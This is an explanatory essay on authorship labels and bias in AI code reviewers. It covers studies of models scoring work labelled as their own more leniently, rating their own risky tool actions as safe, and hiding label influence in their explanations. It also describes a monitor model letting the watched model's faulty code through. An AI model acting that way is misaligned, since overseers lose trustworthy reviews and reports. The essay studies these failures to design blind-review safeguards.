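> Coding agent 17, an AI system, sent this report. Our software checked its signature, and nobody has changed the report since 14:02 today. The agent reports that all 412 tests passed, but nobody has rerun them. It also considers the change safe to release, but nobody has reviewed that judgement.

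The label treats authorship, the test count and safety separately, as Langlois and Seignobos advised for the parts of a document. If the reviewer reruns the tests, only the second paragraph should change, for example to "Priya Shah reran the tests on the current code at 14:40, and all 412 passed." The company should name agent 17 as the sender only if its signatures identify individual agents. Otherwise it should describe the sender as one of the company's agents.

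The details also make clear what the AI system did. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite earlier evidence that readers distrust headlines marked "AI-generated" partly because they assume that AI did all the work. If a person wrote the report and an AI system only corrected its grammar, "AI-generated" would mislead the manager about whose claims she was reading. An accurate label would be "Priya Shah wrote this report and used AI to correct the grammar."

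The company has to explain on the approval screen what a missing label means, because an unlabeled report can't carry that explanation. The company's software signs every report, so the screen can show a firm instruction: "This report has no valid signature, and we don't know who sent it. Do not approve the change." A social media platform fails to detect many AI images, so it can't draw the same conclusion from a missing label. It could tell users, "We label AI images when we detect them. An image without a label may still be AI-generated, and a real photograph may have a false caption."

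The company should then test whether people understand the new label, as Google did with the padlock. It could also give managers true and false reports from its archive, some with the old label and some with the new. Suppose that with "Verified authentic" they accept 95% of the true reports and 80% of the false ones, and that with the new label they accept 90% and 30%. If the company only surveyed how much managers trusted the reports, the old label would probably score higher, even though managers accept more than twice as many false reports with it.

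## Showing or hiding the author's name when an AI system is the reviewer

The payments company's forty agents can propose more changes in a day than its staff can read, so the company may want another AI system to review them first. Many developers already work this way. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million proposed software changes written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. At least one AI product reviewed 248,641 of them. In 208,145 cases, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it. Such cases rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third.

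According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. A retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site.

An AI reviewer often learns who wrote a change from an account name, a file name or a line of text. The effect of knowing the author is easier to measure in a model than in a person, because a model can judge the same text thousands of times without remembering earlier readings.

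### Changing only the name

To isolate the effect of a name, researchers give the reviewing model the same text and change only the stated author. The model's replies vary from run to run, so researchers repeat the test many times and compare averages.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing quality of four texts from 0 to 10. He had written the texts himself, and they included an overview of junior chess in Wales and a sample answer to an exam question. Each text appeared under six file names: one neutral, two with a person's name and three with the name of an AI system. Each model rated each text under each file name 152 times, giving 10,944 ratings.

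On average, GPT-6.1 Sol scored files that named an AI system 0.09 points lower than the same texts under Popov's first name or no name. Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 lower, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 higher. These small averages can hide large jumps in individual scores. Sonnet answered 3.5, 4.5 or 5.8 about three-quarters of the time, so an average rise of 0.13 could mean that one reply in ten jumped from 4.5 to 5.8.

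The effect also varied between documents. Naming a rival AI system as the author, rather than giving no name, raised Sonnet's rating of the chess text by 0.77 points but lowered its rating of a teaching assignment by 0.11. Sonnet rated the exam answer 0.75 points higher when the file named Claude than when it named a rival, but rated a book extract 0.56 points lower. A company therefore couldn't correct Sonnet's ratings by adding a fixed amount for each name.

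Popov then collected 25,920 ratings of 90 AI-written texts. This time all three models scored texts lower under AI names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. Sonnet may have changed direction partly because the comparison left out files with no author's name.

The name's effect also depends on how it reaches the model. Popov had to paste the file names into the prompt because the service he used cut them off. In a small test with one text, naming Claude in the prompt raised Sonnet's average score from 3.56 to 4.25, but when Sonnet read an uploaded file, the same name lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. Results from one setup may not apply to another.

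### "Your own", "another model's" and "human"

A reviewer may also be told only whether the work is its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this on material with no writing style to recognise. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then judged the sets on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers labelled sets as either "your own selection" or from "another language model", and each label was false half the time. Sets with the "own" label scored 0.43 points higher on average, regardless of who had chosen them. Six of the ten models both raised their scores for "own" work and lowered them for "another" model's.

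The same labels also shifted scores for research proposals. Proposals labelled "own" scored 0.20 points higher overall on a ten-point scale but 0.12 points lower for feasibility.

Labeling a text as human- or AI-written can have a larger effect. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, Raymond Queneau's retellings of one trivial story in many styles. They paired each passage with an AI-written version and asked judges which better matched the intended style. In their first study, 13 AI judges chose the AI version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The gap between the last two figures, 34.3 percentage points, was two and a half times the gap for human judges. In a larger study, with 14 models both writing and judging, the gap for AI judges was 25.8 points.

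Queneau's fame doesn't seem to explain this, because the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar gap in a follow-up to the first study. But the judges were mid-2025 models assessing literary style, so the result may not apply to code.

These findings are compatible with those of Chae and colleagues, because a model might prefer work labelled as its own to work labelled as another model's, and still prefer work labelled as a human's to both.

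An overseer can't tell from a reviewer's explanation whether the author's name affected its judgment. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six older models to choose between two responses and give a reason. The models tended to favour responses labelled as human over those labelled as AI, but the share of explanations that mentioned the source rarely exceeded 2%. Swapping the date labels "1950" and "2025" also shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing by 71 percentage points, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. To find out whether a name matters, an overseer has to swap the names and run the review again.

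### Judging work the model has just produced

A coding agent can also review its own change before anyone else sees it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge their own work more leniently in this position, even though the work is the same.

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each marked as the user's or its own. The researchers had models write fixes for real software faults, then rate how likely each fix was to be correct. They compared three arrangements:

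1. In a fresh context, the fix arrived in a user's message, with none of the conversation that had produced it.
2. In the "previous turn" arrangement, the fix appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating.
3. In the "same turn" arrangement, the model wrote the fix and rated it in a single reply.

The faults came with tests, so the researchers knew which fixes worked. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated correct fixes from incorrect ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

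When GPT-5 rated its own code, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same turn. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect fixes, there are 10,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect fix. A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 means that the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from about 100 to about 1,100. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for incorrect code, which is what a reviewer most needs to catch.

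Telling a model who wrote the code shifted its ratings much less than placing the code in the conversation as the model's own work. In a fresh context, the researchers told each model that it had written an insecure fix itself, that another model had written the fix, or nothing about who wrote it. A model's average ratings in these three conditions were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale.

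Khullar and colleagues also asked models to rate the risk of their own actions with simulated tools. A model sometimes gave an action the lowest possible risk rating straight after taking it, but rated the same action as very risky in a fresh context. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving the model more room to reason before answering didn't consistently help.

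A reviewer could easily pass a company's tests and still do worse on the agent's own changes, because developers often test with a fixed set of examples from other sources, and the leniency was much weaker for work the model hadn't produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the code as Claude's own. The experiments used short, simple conversations and models that are now several generations old, so the size of the effect in a current agent's day-long session is unknown.

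A fresh context removes the leniency but may not help a reviewer find more errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors found. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, not significantly better than the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. Even the fresh reviews found only 27% of the planted errors. The evidence is limited because Song excluded one set of results whose records could not be verified, and including it would have made the difference between fresh and single reviews significant.

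### Why stated authorship seems to matter in some experiments and not others

Khullar and colleagues found little effect from stating the author, which seems to conflict with the label experiments. Much of the conflict disappears when the results are put on the same scale. Popov's average shifts of 0.1 to 0.2 points and the shift in overall scores for research proposals would both fit within the half-point range that Khullar and colleagues treat as small. The result for story elements is larger, at 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

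The 25.8-point gap for literary style comes from choices between two passages, where a small shift in ratings can change many verdicts. Suppose a judge rates the two passages equally on average, but the difference between its ratings varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of half a point. If swapping the labels moved that difference by a third of a point, the judge would choose the passage favored by the swap about 26 percentage points more often.

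A label's effect probably also depends on the kind of judgement. Readers can often see that code is insecure, but they can't determine how original a set of story elements is from the elements alone, so a label can influence that judgement more. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study tasks with verifiable answers, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Khullar and colleagues haven't established why a fix's place in the conversation has such a strong effect. They suggest that models trained to behave as coherent agents may keep their judgments consistent with their earlier actions. An overseer should remove both the name and the conversation, because deleting only "you wrote this" from the instructions would leave the larger problem in place.

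### Favouring its own work without a label

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers over better ones. Early studies found a good deal of it, but some of what they measured was ordinary error. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right answer, and will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being the better choice. Subtracting the chance it gave to other models' wrong answers left only 6.5 percentage points. About half of the findings from the earlier experiments they repeated were no longer statistically significant. Chae and colleagues found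 no overall self-preference in unlabelled judgements once they allowed for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that mostly used only two adjacent scores on each criterion.

But some self-preference seems real. In Popov's second study, with neutral file names, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored texts from their own model families 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected. Sonnet scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower.

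Models may favour familiar work without being able to identify it as their own. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models one piece of code at a time and asked whether they had written it. Giving equal weight to a model's own code and other models' code, accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. When choosing between two pieces, the models mostly claimed the longer and better documented one. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly claimed GPT-5's code in about two-thirds of the comparisons between their code. An AI reviewer may therefore favour thorough-looking code, whoever wrote it.

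### When a name is a reason to change the verdict

An author's name can still help a reviewer who can look up that author's track record. If 30% of agent 23's past database changes were faulty, its next one deserves more suspicion than an identical-looking change from an agent with a 5% fault rate, because reviewers miss some faults.

The author's record matters only for what the reviewer can't settle by reading. A reviewer would commit the genetic fallacy if it rated the same paragraph as clearer, or the same line of code as safer, because of the author's name.

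*Prestige over merit (2025)* shows how an AI reviewer can misuse authors' names. When an AI peer reviewer saw who had written a manuscript, it recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often than for the same manuscript without names, a reduction of about a quarter. Institutional prestige had the strongest influence, and women at low-prestige institutions received an additional penalty. A laboratory's record of results that others have reproduced might justify some extra trust in data that a reviewer can't inspect, but a famous university's name is a poor substitute for that record, and an author's sex isn't relevant to it.

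Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, express the distinction mathematically. In their experiments, AI agents answered a question, saw another agent's answer and could then change their own. When two agents disagreed, the researchers measured how much more often an agent adopted the other's answer than kept its own. In their model, this difference is

[(*b*ₒ − *b*ₛ) + (*w*ₒ − *w*ₛ)] / *T*.

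Here *b*ₒ and *b*ₛ are how strongly the agent already believes the other's answer and its own. The weights *w*ₒ and *w*ₛ are what it adds to each answer because of who gave it, and *T* is the total strength of its beliefs after the update. Removing the labels that mark answers as the agent's own or a peer's makes the two weights equal. For one version of Qwen, this reduced the difference from 0.608 to 0.024, so nearly all of the model's deference came from the labels.

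Equal weights made sense in this experiment because the agents were copies of the same model. If one agent had a much better record on similar questions, its answer would deserve more weight. The company therefore needs a way to use the record without letting the name affect how the reviewer reads the code.

### Judging first and revealing the author afterwards

Forensic scientists face a similar problem. An examiner who sees a suspect's fingerprint first may start finding matching features in a smudged print from the crime scene. *Biased and Biasing* describes a remedy called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the crime scene evidence before seeing the suspect's material. The FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this order after wrongly identifying a man named Mayfield. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version, which puts the least biasing,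 most objective and most relevant information first.

The payments company could adapt this as follows:

1. Software removes account names, file names and author lines from the change. It also has to remove less obvious marks. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified many AI authors from standard text that agents add to their changes, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author.
2. The reviewing model receives the code, the requirements and the test runner's log in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the change.
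3. It states the probability that the change is faulty and gives its reasons. Software stores this verdict where the model can't revise it.
4. Software looks up the author's record on comparable changes and adjusts the probability by a fixed rule.
5. The release manager sees the blind verdict, the author's record and the adjusted figure.

One suitable rule uses odds, meaning the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. Let *q* be the blind probability, *b* the share of all reviewed changes that are faulty, and *r* the share for this author. Then

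adjusted odds = *q*/(1 − *q*) × [*r*/(1 − *r*)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

Suppose 10% of all changes are faulty and the blind reviewer estimates a 20% chance that this one is faulty. If agent 17 wrote it, and 5% of that agent's comparable changes are faulty, the chance falls to about 11%. If agent 23 wrote it, and 30% of its comparable changes are faulty, the chance rises to about 49%. If the author has no record, the chance stays at 20%, even if the reviewer recognizes the name.

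The rule assumes that the reviewer's probabilities are accurate on average and that the reviewer spots each agent's faults equally well. The company can test both assumptions on old changes whose outcomes it knows. It should also use a cautious value of *r* when an agent's record is short.

The reviewing model never has to see the name in this procedure, because ordinary software makes the adjustment. A human forensic examiner can't forget a suspect's name after seeing it, but the company can start a new context whenever it needs an independent reading.

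### What blinding costs

Hiding the author can remove useful information. If agent 23 often forgets to update one particular table, a reviewer who knows this can look there first. Some forensic scientists have similarly argued that context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports Bill Thompson's reply, in which he calculated that irrelevant context can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads examiners to accept weaker matches. A known weakness of agent 23 is relevant, however, so the company could store the blind verdict and then ask for a second, targeted review. It should judge any new fault by what the reviewer finds in the code.

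Khullar and colleagues point out that a separate session also costs more than asking the original agent a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the existing conversation. The saving may justify having the original agent review a spelling correction, but probably not a change to the settlement database.

The company should hide the author's name only from the reviewer. The release manager needs to know if the same model version wrote and reviewed the change, because the author and reviewer may then make the same errors.

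Writing style can also reveal an author, or at least the kind of author, when the name is hidden. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *AI–AI bias* that language models chose items with AI-written descriptions more often than people did, even though the descriptions had no author labels. Hiding names from an AI reviewer could therefore remove the advantage of a "human" label but leave human contractors at a disadvantage because of how they write.

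Rewriting answers to hide who wrote them only partly reduces an AI judge's preference for its own. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) replaced two words in a judge's own answers with synonyms, and the judge became less likely to prefer its own wrong answers. They then had the judge paraphrase the competing answers too, so that both were in its style. Self-preference increased again, apparently because the judge now chose the answer it agreed with. Rewriting would not remove this preference unless it changed what the answers claim.

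Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and other documentation from code, renamed variables and standardised the layout. The programs still passed their tests as often as before, and the models lost most of their remaining ability to identify authors. But the reviewer could no longer see comments that might have explained the code, and a simple classifier trained on the models' code could still identify most of the authors.

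If a reviewer recognises agent 17's style and judges its changes more leniently, adjusting the verdict for agent 17's good record would count that record twice. The company can check for this by comparing blind verdicts with known outcomes for each agent. If the reviewer underestimates faults in agent 17's changes but not in other agents', the company should reduce the adjustment or use a different reviewer.

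Deliberate cooperation between models would be harder to prevent. Barkhordar and Thapa cite an experiment in which researchers trained a monitoring model to recognise code from the model it was supposed to watch, and it could still let that model's bad code through after they had removed the comments. If the company suspects such cooperation, it should rely on checks that don't involve the reviewer's judgement, such as rerunning all 412 tests on a separate server.
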